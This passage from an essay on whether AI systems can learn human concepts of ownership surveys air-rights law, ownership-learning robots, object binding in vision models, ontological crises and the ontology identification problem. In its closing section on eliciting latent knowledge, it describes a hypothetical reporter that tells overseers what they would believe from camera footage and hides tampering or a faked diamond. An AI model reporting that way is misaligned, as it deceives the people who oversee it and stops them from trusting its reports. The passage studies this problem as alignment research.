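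According to Justia's summary, the Court treated the air above the minimum safe altitude of flight as a public highway. That altitude was 500 feet for daytime flights, according to Air & Space Magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?*. The Court did not set a height at which private ownership ends. The flights were a taking of the Causbys' property because they were low and frequent enough to interfere directly with the use of the land, so one bomber a year at 83 feet might not have been a taking.

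A surveyor could not draw such a boundary, because it depends on how often planes fly over and what people are doing below. Dissenting later in *Chongris v. Corrigan*, Douglas (1972) recalled the Court's view that planes that skim the surface without touching it appropriate the use of the land as much as a more conventional entry does. A lower court had valued the Causbys' loss at $2,000. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not established exactly what right the government had taken, or for how long.

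Real landowners had one advantage over the Flatlanders, because their concept of ownership included an explicit rule about the third dimension. Judges rejected that rule once people had a use for the sky. An agent that had learned the old concept perfectly, including the rule, would have agreed with the Court that the bombers wronged the Causbys, but it would also have counted every high flight over a farm as a trespass.

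### Which redrawing pays?

Sotala guesses that people made this change because high flights do landowners no harm, flying would be hopelessly difficult if pilots needed everybody's permission, and nobody could have enforced a ban. In his account, people revised the concept of landownership by considering which version would best give them what they valued, including abstract things such as the right to own. He hopes that an AI that learned a new dimension could likewise revise its old concepts in whichever way produced the most reward, with the reward still defined over its old model.

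That last condition is the best part of the proposal. A model with no concept of air rights could still represent the Causbys' hens and their sleep. An agent could learn that low flights deprive the Causbys of things the agent already cares about, without first deciding where their land ends.

When a new kind of event has no familiar consequences, the agent has no basis for judging it. In *Bernstein v Skyviews*, an English case from the 1970s, a company had photographed a landowner's house from the air without his permission. The judge limited the owner's rights above his land to the height necessary for its ordinary use and enjoyment, and the claim failed. The flight had harmed no crops or animals, so an agent that scored it by the old model would have found no loss and could not have learned from the score that a view from above might be worth protecting.

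It also matters whose reward the agent is trying to increase. Suppose a new air route crosses a line of farms. The farmers gain most if they own everything above their land, because they can charge for passage or refuse it. The airline gains most if they own only the surface, because it can then fly at any height without paying. Sotala accepts that people with different experiences redefined ownership differently, and that some landowners no doubt cared more about controlling everything above their land than about other people's convenience. He adds that they might have changed their minds once they saw the value of flying for themselves. This could explain how a society comes to agree. But an agent gets its rewards from whoever trains it, and if the airline trains it, the agent may learn a concept of ownership that gives the farmers only the surface.

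The agent could instead add up everybody's rewards. If a flight path reduced the farmers' reward by 10 units and increased the airline's by 15, the agent would draw the boundary to let the planes through. But property rights are supposed to hold even when somebody else would gain more by ignoring them. In *Causby*, the Court held that the government had to pay the Causbys, even though a country at war presumably got more from its bombers than they got from their chickens.

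### An AI that never had our concepts

Sotala's agent starts with human concepts and outgrows them. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider AI systems that may never have had human concepts. The "content" of an output is what it means, and its "metasemantics" is whatever gives it that meaning. For a person's name, the metasemantics might be the chain of speakers that leads back to the person. An AI's outputs can have alien content without alien metasemantics, or the reverse.

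To illustrate alien content, the two philosophers imagine giving a system medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some instances: a few hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. We may have no word for what these share and, unlike the speakers who lack a word for green, we may also be unable to build one from the words we have.

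Alien metasemantics is harder to notice because the output can be ordinary English. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", we still need an argument that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the meaning of a sentence from the language model GPT-3 might depend on how Common Crawl, the web archive used in its training, extracted and stored text. If so, a household assistant could print "the bicycle belongs to the guest" without having the guest's concept of belonging, or even of a bicycle.

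Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. Nobody can give exactly that law to a system that has no concept of injury or harm. A property rule raises the same problem twice, because the system needs both a concept of the owned thing and a concept of owning.

Even so, Cappelen and Dever argue that people could communicate with such a system, or at least do something close to communicating. One way is "bridging", which pairs an alien content with a human one that resembles it, overlaps with it or does the same job. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, but a listener who treated every "ouch" as a report would still follow most conversations. An agent might likewise store no facts about ownership, only penalties for moving certain things without certain people's agreement. We could read a large penalty for moving the bicycle as "the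 guest owns it" and usually be right. (The example about penalties is not theirs.)

In "integration", people instead adopt the alien concept as their own. To do this, we would need to know what gives the system's outputs their meaning. We can easily define "gloobish" as whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes, but we learn almost nothing from that definition.

Where the match is still unclear, they recommend asking what role a concept plays. For the First Law, this means checking whether facts about human flourishing determine one of the AI's concepts. For property, we could similarly check whether one of its concepts tracks who has to ask whom before using a thing. I find this more promising than looking for a perfect match between objects, but an approximate match is less useful for a rule than for a conversation, because a listener who misunderstands can ask again, while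 a robot with a slightly wrong boundary may throw out the guest's front wheel before anyone can correct it.

Their optimism also comes partly from the systems they had in mind, which they call "fundamentally different, but not alien". People built those systems to sort things that people care about, such as ducks, tumours and borrowers.

### The same dents in the same door

An AI and its owner deal with the same objects, which is a reason to expect them to share some concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts of everyday things such as tables, trees and people are unlikely to become alien as AI advances, provided that the system has already learned to pick those things out reliably. A weak image classifier may recognise dogs by a confused mixture of cues, but a better one uses features closer to those that people use, and its successors may find no better ones. The essay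 also argues that alien concepts are very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts.

Helen's car illustrates where the pressure towards shared concepts could come from. Suppose it has a dent in the left door and half a tank of fuel. When it leaves the garage, the new outcar also has a dent in the left door and half a tank of fuel. A robot with separate records for incars and outcars has to copy every such detail at each crossing. With 200 details and two crossings a day, that makes 146,000 copies a year. A robot with a single record for the car avoids this copying, so a robot with limited memory and time would have good reason to develop the concept of a car.

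This is one possible answer to the "division problem" that Hirsch posed in *Dividing reality* (1993), the problem of why it seems reasonable for our words to divide up the world in ordinary ways rather than others. Work on natural latents expresses a related idea mathematically. Some researchers also report that separately trained AI systems come to represent the world in similar ways.

The argument is more reassuring about the bicycle than about the guest's ownership of it. The essay on alien concepts puts chess pawns in a separate category, as things people invented for a purpose. Any piece of wood can serve as a pawn, and nobody would group pawns together without already having the game in mind. Parcels and shares seem closer to pawns than to dogs. The air 490 feet above the Causbys' farm was much like the air at 510 feet, and an observer with perfect instruments would have had no reason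 to draw a line between them unless it was interested in how people treat land.

An AI that works among people needs to predict what they do, and a concept like ownership would help, since it explains why people lock their bicycles and whom they sue. According to the abstract of Sotala's 2015 paper, published by MIRI, the human brain seems to generate its concepts by a relatively limited set of rules, so an AI that used similar criteria might learn similar concepts. Sotala counted the social nature of concepts among the major challenges. Even an AI that overcame this challenge might use ownership only to predict people and leave it out of its own plans, much as a burglar can know who owns what and still steal.

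## Do present AI systems pick out the objects that people own?

Robots can already keep track of people's belongings, at least in laboratories, and some usually name the right owner. But people mostly determine what these robots treat as objects, through ready-made blocks, lists of categories or a user's own words. Experiments on image models so far suggest that a network that learned without such help would only partly match the way people divide a scene into objects.

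### A robot that learned what not to throw away

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) had a Baxter robot store the probability that each person owned each object. The probabilities for one object could add up to more than one, because people can own things jointly. The robot also stored permissions for particular objects ("don't throw this wallet away") and general norms, such as a ban on throwing away anything that somebody owns. If it was 75% sure that Alexis owned a wallet, it avoided throwing it away only if the user had set the threshold below 75%.

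Suppose the robot reaches for a mug and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn from this that the mug is Casey's, that it should leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The system could store all three. Given a series of permissions, it searched for a general rule that covered the forbidden objects and as few of the allowed ones as possible. It predicted who owned an unclaimed object from the object's position, its colour and when each person had last handled it.

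The robot could also reason backwards from a ban to an owner. Suppose it already knows the norm against throwing away owned things, and puts the probability that Alexis owns a mug at 0.5 and that Blake does at 0.2. If these are independent, the probability that at least one of them owns it is

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Someone now forbids the robot to throw the mug away, and no other norm could explain the ban. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Alexis owns the mug rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83, and the probability that Blake owns it rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33.

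The measurements come from a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each. After learning the owners and permissions for half the blocks, the system predicted ownership of the rest with an accuracy of about 0.90. This was fairly easy because each owner's blocks lay close together and owners handled their own blocks about a hundred times as often as other people did. In another test, the robot had to throw away everything the norms did not protect, without knowing the norms beforehand. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, while a robot that assumed it could do anything would have made 15.

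A video of the physical robot shows a weakness. The robot refuses when a second person tells it to throw away the first person's object, but it throws the object away after the second person claims to be the sole owner.

All of this assumes that the objects have already been picked out, which is the step that matters most here. The robot's norms have the same form as the rule in the guest's house, with a variable for the object. The simulation supplied 20 separate objects as values for that variable, so the robot never had to work out whether a lid and its box were one thing or two.

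### Asking whose cup it is

More recent systems use language models to work out who owns what. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulated home with 34 objects and a family of three. For each object, the language model gave each person an ownership score between 0 and 1. It based the scores on people's jobs and family roles, on nearby and similar-looking objects, and on a record of who had used what.

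The researchers then used a method called conformal prediction to turn these scores into a list of plausible owners. They scored objects whose owners they knew and chose a cut-off low enough that the list would include a true owner at least 80% of the time. When the result for an object was still too uncertain, the robot asked the family.

With questions, the system named exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of the objects. It needed about 28 questions to do so, for 34 objects. Without questions, it got 57.4% right, slightly fewer than the 58.8% achieved by a simple rule that whoever used a thing last owns it. Most of the gain came from the people who answered. (The language model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so a newer one might need to ask less.)

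The link between using a thing and owning it was also partly built into the test. Hashimoto and colleagues assigned ownership themselves and generated the usage records to fit three patterns: objects that only their owner used, objects that others sometimes borrowed, and objects that several people used about equally. The last-user rule was right for every object in the first group but for only 11% of those in the third. In a real house, other people might use the host's kettle as often as the host does without owning any part of it.

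In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks the questions during everyday activities. Their motivating example is a robot that serves coffee in the wrong mug because it doesn't know whose mug is whose. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When the user pours a coffee, the system can mark the cup on the glasses' display and ask about it. Eighteen people tidied a simulated home with three systems: this one, a robot that saved its questions for afterwards, and a robot that they had to teach unprompted. Eleven of them ranked this system first, although the participants' overall workload did not differ significantly between the three.

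Asking people who owns something lets them correct where the robot draws boundaries between objects, as well as its guesses about owners. A user could reply that the cup is theirs but the saucer is their sister's. But the robot must first choose something to ask about, and a question about "this cup" already assumes what counts as one object. If the robot doesn't represent the cup as an object, it can't ask who owns it.

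### When the robot has to find the objects itself

*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) comes closer to the missing step. It uses a four-legged Spot robot that patrols an office, watches people use things and infers who owns them without being told. To do this, the robot itself has to determine which sightings are of the same object.

A detector first picks out things that fit a list of categories, such as bottles, chairs and couches. The system then computes a numerical description of each one's appearance and compares it with descriptions stored from earlier sightings. If the new description is similar enough to one group of sightings, and clearly more similar to that group than to any other, the system adds it to the group. Each group counts as one object in the robot's memory. For things that seldom move, such as chairs and tables, the system can also use position, treating a chair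 in about the same place as the same chair. If two colleagues swapped identical chairs overnight, a robot relying on position would keep each owner's name attached to the place instead of the chair.

In a test on images from the office, the chosen detector found 88 of 158 labelled objects and raised only two or three false alarms. Grouping the sightings by object was harder. The best method had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean that it never split one object into several or merged several into one. Splitting was the more common error. The data also contain a couch that sometimes appears as a bed. The system merges groups only within a category, so it could list that couch as two possessions.

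To test how much such errors matter for ownership, the researchers ran the system on three hours of a television sitcom and asked it 30 questions about who owned what. It got 84% right. They then damaged its records. Deleting 40% of the sightings lowered the score only to 81%. But when they broke up 20% of the tracks, so that one identity looked like several, and removed the names attached to them, the score fell to 64%. Swapping identities consistently, at a rate of 50%, lowered it to 50%. The system could miss many sightings of a thing as long as it knew which sightings went together. This supports treating persistence as a separate question from detection, although removing the names must account for some of the drop to 64%.

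Huber and colleagues also report 100% accuracy on ownership in another test, but that test had only five ownership questions, and its invented record of a day at the office gave every object a stable identity from the start. In trials, the real robot went to the correct one of two similar backpacks in nine runs out of ten, and did equally well after someone had moved one of them. A run counted as successful if the robot stopped within a metre of the target, which a robot can do without knowing where the backpack ends or whether the jacket draped over it belongs to the same person.

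The objects in all four systems come from people. Tan and colleagues defined the blocks, the users of the smart glasses talk about cups, and the detectors use categories that people have named. These systems therefore show that a machine can learn something about owners once it picks out roughly the same objects we do, but they can't show that it will arrive at those objects without people supplying them.

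### Which parts of an image belong together?

Some image models learn without labels, so they are a better test. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. This design does not mark where a cup ends. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the numbers still contain information about which patches belong to the same object, in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*

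They left each network unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on pairs of patches from photographs in which people had outlined the objects. If x and y are the lists of numbers for two patches, the probe's score has the form

s(x, y) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where the probe learns the table of weights W and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means "same object".

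The probe was right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2-Large, a network trained without labels to represent altered versions of the same picture consistently. A classifier that always answered "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The probe made about 64% fewer errors than that. It also did better than probes that first assigned each patch to a class such as "dog" or "chair", which suggests that the network represents more than an object's class. In one picture, the probe could tell overlapping deer apart.

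Designers can also build the grouping into the network. In Slot Attention, a small set of "slots" compete for the features of an image, which forces the network to divide the scene into a few units. Li and colleagues note that adding this module to a transformer makes the network harder to scale and train. Their result suggests that designers may not need the module. Finding a signal with a probe does not prove that the network uses it, but they report that removing the signal made the network worse at later tasks.

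A preprint by an independent researcher makes the 90% figure look less reassuring. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, points out that two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well just by linking neighbours. He measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance d between two patches that really do belong to one object. The probability of "same object" followed the curve

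P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

which falls quickly at first and then levels off at c. On one set of photographs, using the newer model DINOv3, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. So for two distant parts of one object, the probe was slightly more likely to answer "different" than "same". Some decline is unsurprising, as Singal says, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

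Three of his other findings bear directly on the guest's bicycle:

- Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. A bicycle that fills the robot's view is a large object, with its two wheels at opposite ends.
- The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Two bicycles of the same model against one wall are the case where a property rule most needs to tell objects apart.
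- The probe grouped a part, such as a handle, with the whole mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug. That suits an owner who thinks of the mug as one thing. But a neighbour's child seat bolted to the guest's bicycle looks like part of the bicycle, so the same tendency would probably hand it to the guest.

The last comparison is an inference, since a child seat is not one of the parts he discusses. Partly hiding an object made no difference once he had accounted for its size, which is more encouraging for a robot working in a cluttered hall.

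### Two mugs behind a screen

These probes use still photographs, so they cannot test whether a network treats a thing as the same thing later. Testing that requires a world model. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) writes that researchers want different things from such models, and that a model that meets one demand can fail another. A state that is sufficient to predict what a camera will see next need not contain lasting objects. Kim recommends testing memory with tasks in which things disappear behind other things, or the camera leaves a place and comes back.

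Even a test with a screen can miss what an owner cares about. Suppose the guest's white mug and the host's identical white mug both slide behind a screen, and one of them comes out. A model that predicts "a white mug will appear on the left" is right whichever mug it is. Its predicted video could match the real one in every pixel, and it might still have no record of whether the guest's mug came out. To keep that record, the model has to follow each mug's path behind the screen, and ordinary scores for video prediction give it no credit for doing so. (The example is not Kim's.)

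Models that learn to act may be even less likely to keep track of the mugs. Kim describes a group of systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, that keep mainly the information that affects reward. If a household robot were rewarded for serving coffee, both mugs would be equally good, and its model could drop the difference between them. A rule added later about the guest's mug would then have nothing in the model to refer to. The remedy would be to make ownership affect the reward during training, so that the robot earns less when it loses track of the mug.

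### Do different networks end up with the same objects?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If that were true of objects, a designer who had learned to find the bicycle in one model would find it more easily in the next.

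The experiments on binding give only indirect and mixed evidence on this. In its favour, Singal found much the same pattern in DINOv3 and in CLIP, a network that learned by matching pictures to captions. The value of λ was about 7.6 patches in CLIP, compared with 5.5 in DINOv3, and the two curves levelled off at almost the same height. But the signal was close to chance in a network of similar size that learned by filling in missing patches of pictures. Li and colleagues had also found a weak signal in that kind of network, where their probe scored 76.3%, less than four points above the trivial baseline.

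A defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that it describes where models are heading as they improve, so one weak network proves little. But greater size did not always help, since the probe scored slightly lower on the giant version of DINOv2 (88.8%) than on the large one. What a network learned to do seems to have mattered more than its size, which is a reason for caution about an AI whose training differs greatly from today's.

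Agreement between networks would also be limited evidence that other AI systems pick out the same objects, because these networks learned from photographs taken by people, who tend to photograph whole cups, cars and dogs. That shared source might partly explain why two networks agree with each other and with us. An agent that learned from vibration sensors or network traffic would not share it.

### Forks, party walls and folders

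Even a perfect score on these tests would show only that a network's outlines match the annotators' outlines. The annotators outlined visible objects, but people often own things in other units.

The owner of a boxed cutlery set with six forks may think of the set as one possession and its forks as interchangeable, so that losing one fork spoils the set but swapping two changes nothing. A good detector still finds six forks, and a good probe tells them apart. If everyone sat in the same place at dinner for a week, a robot that infers owners from repeated use might wrongly conclude that each member of the family owned a fork.

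A duplex, a building divided into two homes, raises the opposite problem. It can have one roof and one unbroken front, so a network that groups the whole façade together has correctly found a building. But if the two halves have different owners, a painter robot needs to find the boundary between them, which runs through the middle of a wall and may not be visible in the image. The robot could find that boundary using the title plan, even where a better camera would not help.

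A shared folder has no patches. Suppose Mira creates a folder in her own account and lets Tom edit it, and both use it daily. The ownership trackers described above have a category for shared things, and Huber and colleagues instruct their system to use it when the evidence of use is spread across several people. By that standard, the folder belongs to Mira and Tom together. But Mira may be able to remove Tom's access while he can't remove hers. "Shared" can mean that two people own a thing or that one of them lets the other use it, and a log of who opened the folder looks the same in both cases.

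A test for owned units would need a different answer key. Researchers could ask each person in a household what they would take if they moved out, what they would have to divide, and what they would have to replace as a set, then compare those lists with the items in the robot's memory. Such a list would include "the cutlery" as a single item, and the guest's list should not include the neighbour's child seat.

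## Can a property rule be translated into a new world model?

A household's own list of belongings would still have to use terms from the robot's world model. If the robot later replaces that model, the list may refer to nothing in the new one, which is the ontological crisis that threatened the guest's bicycle. Designers could rewrite the list after every change, but they would first have to understand the new model, which may be too complicated if the robot learned it for itself. They would rather have a procedure that translates the rule automatically.

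### Ann's end of the corridor

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed such a procedure and tried it on a very small world. The agent's initial model is a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to step past an end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells, but its goal is defined only for the four-cell model.

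Suppose that Ann owns the floor of old cells 3 and 4, and that a robot in this corridor must stay off her floor unless she agrees. Writing 1 for each cell that is hers and 0 for each that isn't gives her claim as (0, 0, 1, 1). The robot now needs a list of five numbers. (Nobody owns anything in de Blanc's corridor. Ann and the arithmetic about her claim are additions to his example.)

The method searches for a map, φ, from the new cells to the old ones. For each new cell, φ gives a probability for each old cell, so it can represent uncertainty about which old cell matches. A second map runs from the old cells to the new ones. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse of φ.

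With good maps between the old and new models, the robot can use either model to make the other's predictions. For example, if the robot is in new cell 4 and steps right, the new model predicts that it will reach cell 5. If the robot instead translates its position into the old model, predicts the step there and translates the result back, it also gets cell 5. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the sensor will read.

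Since the agreement is seldom perfect, the method needs a score. De Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. When the true outcome is certain, the divergence is −ln p, where p is the probability that the approximation gave to that outcome. It is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. A program then searches for the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

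Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of where action x takes the agent in the old and the new model, A₀ and A₁ are tables of what the sensor reads in each cell, and D adds up the divergences column by column. (The paper prints an extra map in each sensor term, which the sizes of the tables rule out. The version here follows its description in words.)

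The program started from random maps and changed them little by little while the total kept falling. Different runs ended in different places. The best of ten produced this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

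To carry the goal over, the agent gives each new cell the average of the old cells' values, weighted by φ. Its original goal then has the value 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as de Blanc thought it should. For Ann's claim, we add the two bottom rows:

(0, 0, 1, 1) → (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 1)

The translation is much weaker in the middle of the corridor than at the ends. If the robot starts in new cell 4 and steps right, the route through the old model correctly gives new cell 5 a probability of 1, so the divergence is zero. If it starts in new cell 3 and steps right, it should arrive in new cell 4, but the route through the old model gives that cell a probability of only 0.360 and gives 0.496 to new cell 5, which is two steps away. The divergence is then −ln 0.360, or about 1.02.

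### Does Ann own half of the middle cell?

The 0.496 is the probability that the new middle cell is the place labelled cell 3 in the old model. It measures uncertainty about the translation, not Ann's share of the cell. If Ann and her neighbour Carl owned the middle cell in equal shares, each would have a definite right, and the robot might need permission from both. Here, the robot doesn't know whether it needs Ann's permission.

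A robot that only multiplied the penalty for trespassing by 0.496 would lose this difference. Suppose that the penalty for trespassing on Ann's floor is 1 and that storing a box in the middle cell is worth 0.6. The expected penalty is 0.496, which is less than 0.6, so the robot stores the box. It would make the same choice every day, wronging Ann each time if the cell is hers.

A rule that gave the cell to whoever more probably owns it would be no better. Carl would win by 0.503 to 0.496, but only because of where the search happened to stop, which depends on its random starting point. The corridor looks the same from both ends, so the mirror image of the table has exactly the same score, and it would give Ann the cell by translating her claim as (0, 0, 0.503, 1, 1).

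The search would also have produced the same φ if Ann had owned different cells. If she had owned old cells 2 and 4, the same table would have given (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 1). The score depends only on how the agent moves and what it senses, so ownership affects φ only if it changes one of those. A deed for "the last two cells on the right" would show that new cell 3 isn't hers, but neither model contains deeds.

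Ownership could affect what the agent senses if, for example, an alarm sounded whenever the robot stepped on Ann's floor. Suppose it sounds in new cells 3, 4 and 5. With the φ above, the old model would give the alarm a probability of only 0.496 in a cell where it always sounds, which adds about 0.70 to the total. This would favor matching new cell 3 with old cell 3. But the robot would be following the alarm, and would keep following it if Ann sold her floor and nobody reset the system.

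De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. A model of 20 objects that can each be in ten places has 10²⁰ states, and φ needs a column for each state. The method also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors.

It may be unnecessary to construct φ this way, because the evidence that overturns a theory usually shows how the old and new descriptions correspond. For example, special relativity changed which velocities are possible, but it came with a rule for combining them that gives almost the old answers at low speeds. A robot would presumably learn of a fifth cell by moving along the corridor, and might notice where the extra cell was. This is a fair objection to searching for φ using only the structure of the two models. But such evidence helps less with Ann's claim, because finding the extra cell doesn't tell the robot who owns it.

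### More detail or more corridor?

The two models don't specify why there are now five cells, and De Blanc's method returns 0.496 under either of two possible explanations. The corridor may be 20 metres long, and the robot now divides it into four-metre cells instead of five-metre ones. Ann owns everything from the 10-metre mark to the right-hand end. The new middle cell runs from 8 to 12 metres, so half of its floor is hers, and we can find which half with a tape measure. Alternatively, the cells may still be five metres long and the corridor 25 metres, not 20. In that case, nobody considered the extra five metres when recording Ann's claim, so somebody has to decide who owns them.

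Pärnpuu (2016) would call the first case a change of granularity and the second a change of context. In his philosophy master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, he argues that researchers have treated several related problems as one, and that some are much easier than others.

The easiest changes of granularity have a "bridge law" that connects the old term to the new one, as physics connects heat to the motion of molecules. Changes are harder when one familiar kind of thing has many physical forms, such as pain, which both people and chimpanzees can feel. The hardest changes are between theories whose concepts have no logical connection, such as mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's. The guest's cup is therefore a fairly easy case, apart from the problem of the many. A bank balance is harder because it can be ink in a book or marks on a disk.

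Even a simple change of granularity can distort a goal. Suppose an agent wants to be as far to the right as possible on a line with positions 0 to 9, and then learns to distinguish positions 0 to 99. If φ drops the last digit, positions 90 to 99 all have the value 9, and an agent at 90 has no reason to move further right. A designer would probably prefer a value that rises smoothly. A φ made of probabilities can smooth out the steps, but someone still has to decide that they should be smoothed.

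People often want a property rule to keep the step. If Ann owns positions 5 to 9 on the old line, translating new positions by dropping their last digit gives her 50 to 99, with a sharp boundary just below 50. Smoothing would create a strip on either side of that boundary where the robot only partly respected her claim. A general preference for smooth translations would therefore improve the first goal but damage the property rule, so the designer has to know which kind of concept they are translating.

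Pärnpuu divides context into environmental and social. To illustrate environmental context, he adapts de Blanc's corridor into a four-by-four grid where the agent can move only along the second row. Then the top row turns out to have five squares. "The right-hand end" could still mean the end of the agent's own row, or it could mean the fifth square at the top, which the agent can't reach. Social context matters for concepts with a normative component, such as "person", because their content depends on how people at a particular time and place talk and behave.

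He doesn't discuss ownership, but it seems to belong with "person". A rule about Ann's cup then contains one word of each kind. A bridge law might translate "cup" into a model of molecules, but no bridge law of physics would translate "Ann's", so the robot would have to learn what it means from what people say and do.

Learning it that way is risky. Pärnpuu points out that a few hundred years ago many societies did not count slaves as persons, and that a machine built on their concept would seem disastrous to us. Such a machine would also have treated human beings as things people can own, and a perfect translation would have preserved that rule through every change in its model of physics. He is also wary of giving machines an idealised concept instead, because nobody has seen what following it to the letter would lead to.

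### Finding the diamond

Even a goal that seems purely physical can be hard to translate. The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a website that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started for discussing AI safety, describes a hypothetical AI that has to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others.

One difficulty is an unknown substrate. A programmer who defines diamond by its atoms relies on current physics, but the AI may adopt a better physics in which atoms are not basic. The other difficulty is an unknown representation. Even if we know exactly what diamonds are, we may not know where to look for them in the AI's world model, which might be a program that predicts camera images extremely well but contains nothing we can recognise as a list of objects.

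Arbital illustrates how badly the substrate problem could turn out with an AI that can only form hypotheses about worlds made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei, this AI can't adopt nuclear physics. Its best available explanation is that it lives in an atomic universe where an enormous computer simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the computer and stops caring what happens in ours. If the same AI had a rule against taking objects that belong to people, it would presumably conclude that Ann's ring contained no real atoms and so wasn't covered by the rule.

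A person using common sense would instead respond to the discovery by deciding that a carbon atom had always been a six-proton nucleus and its electrons. The page calls this step "rebinding" and says that nobody had a formula for it. Rebinding can also settle questions nobody meant to ask. For example, carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, so the AI has to decide whether a crystal of it is diamond. Mira's photograph raised a similar question, since each way of describing what she owned protected her against different things.

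A realistic AI would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics. It would describe an aeroplane by the shape of its wings when reasoning about flight and by its atoms when reasoning about corrosion. Even finding a more efficient way to store its information could change how it represents a diamond.

Two methods have been suggested for finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model. The designer could describe their structure (things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron) and search the model for whatever fits. Or the AI could look for the common cause of a set of pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. The structural search is too broad for a property rule, because every diamond fits the description and Ann owns only one. Pictures of Ann's diamond would work better, since a single stone caused them all. But if somebody replaces it with a good copy, the copy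 causes every later picture.

The AI could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but the page describes a further trap: the AI may also have defined "programmer" in terms of atoms, and so be unable to find one. A commenter there replies that whatever method taught the AI what a programmer is should work again under the new physics. The commenter thinks the difficulty arises only if somebody writes out definitions by hand, which nobody would do in practice. This reply is persuasive about the trap but less reassuring about Ann's diamond, because a designer who lets an AI learn a concept from examples still has to find out which concept it learned.

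### Whose diamond is in the vault?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, addresses that question using the example of a diamond that already has an owner. The report calls it "your diamond"; here it is Ann's. The diamond sits on a pedestal in a vault run by an AI. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences that lead to good footage. But some of those sequences might leave a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, since it predicted the footage correctly. The problem is to train the AI to tell people about it.

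The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would pass this training.

The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. Suppose a person distinguishes three places the diamond could be: the vault, a robber's pack or another country. The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the three places contains it. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two agree when the footage shows what really happened. If a robber has left a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator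 reports that it is still there.

No training example distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator as long as the human answers are correct. If the answers contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces them.

A direct translator may also learn the wrong meanings for words, because training rewards any mapping from words to the predictor's contents under which the labelled answers are true. If Ann's diamond was the only thing ever on the pedestal during training, the translator could learn that "Ann's diamond" means whatever is on the pedestal. A few scenes in which somebody moved her diamond to a shelf and put Carl's in its place would expose this mistake, but not every mistake of this kind.

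Recent mathematical work shows that correct answers alone can guarantee little. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to describe the problem. These are graphs of what affects what, what an agent can observe and what earns it reward. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model. For agents that know enough, truthful and honest answers are the same.

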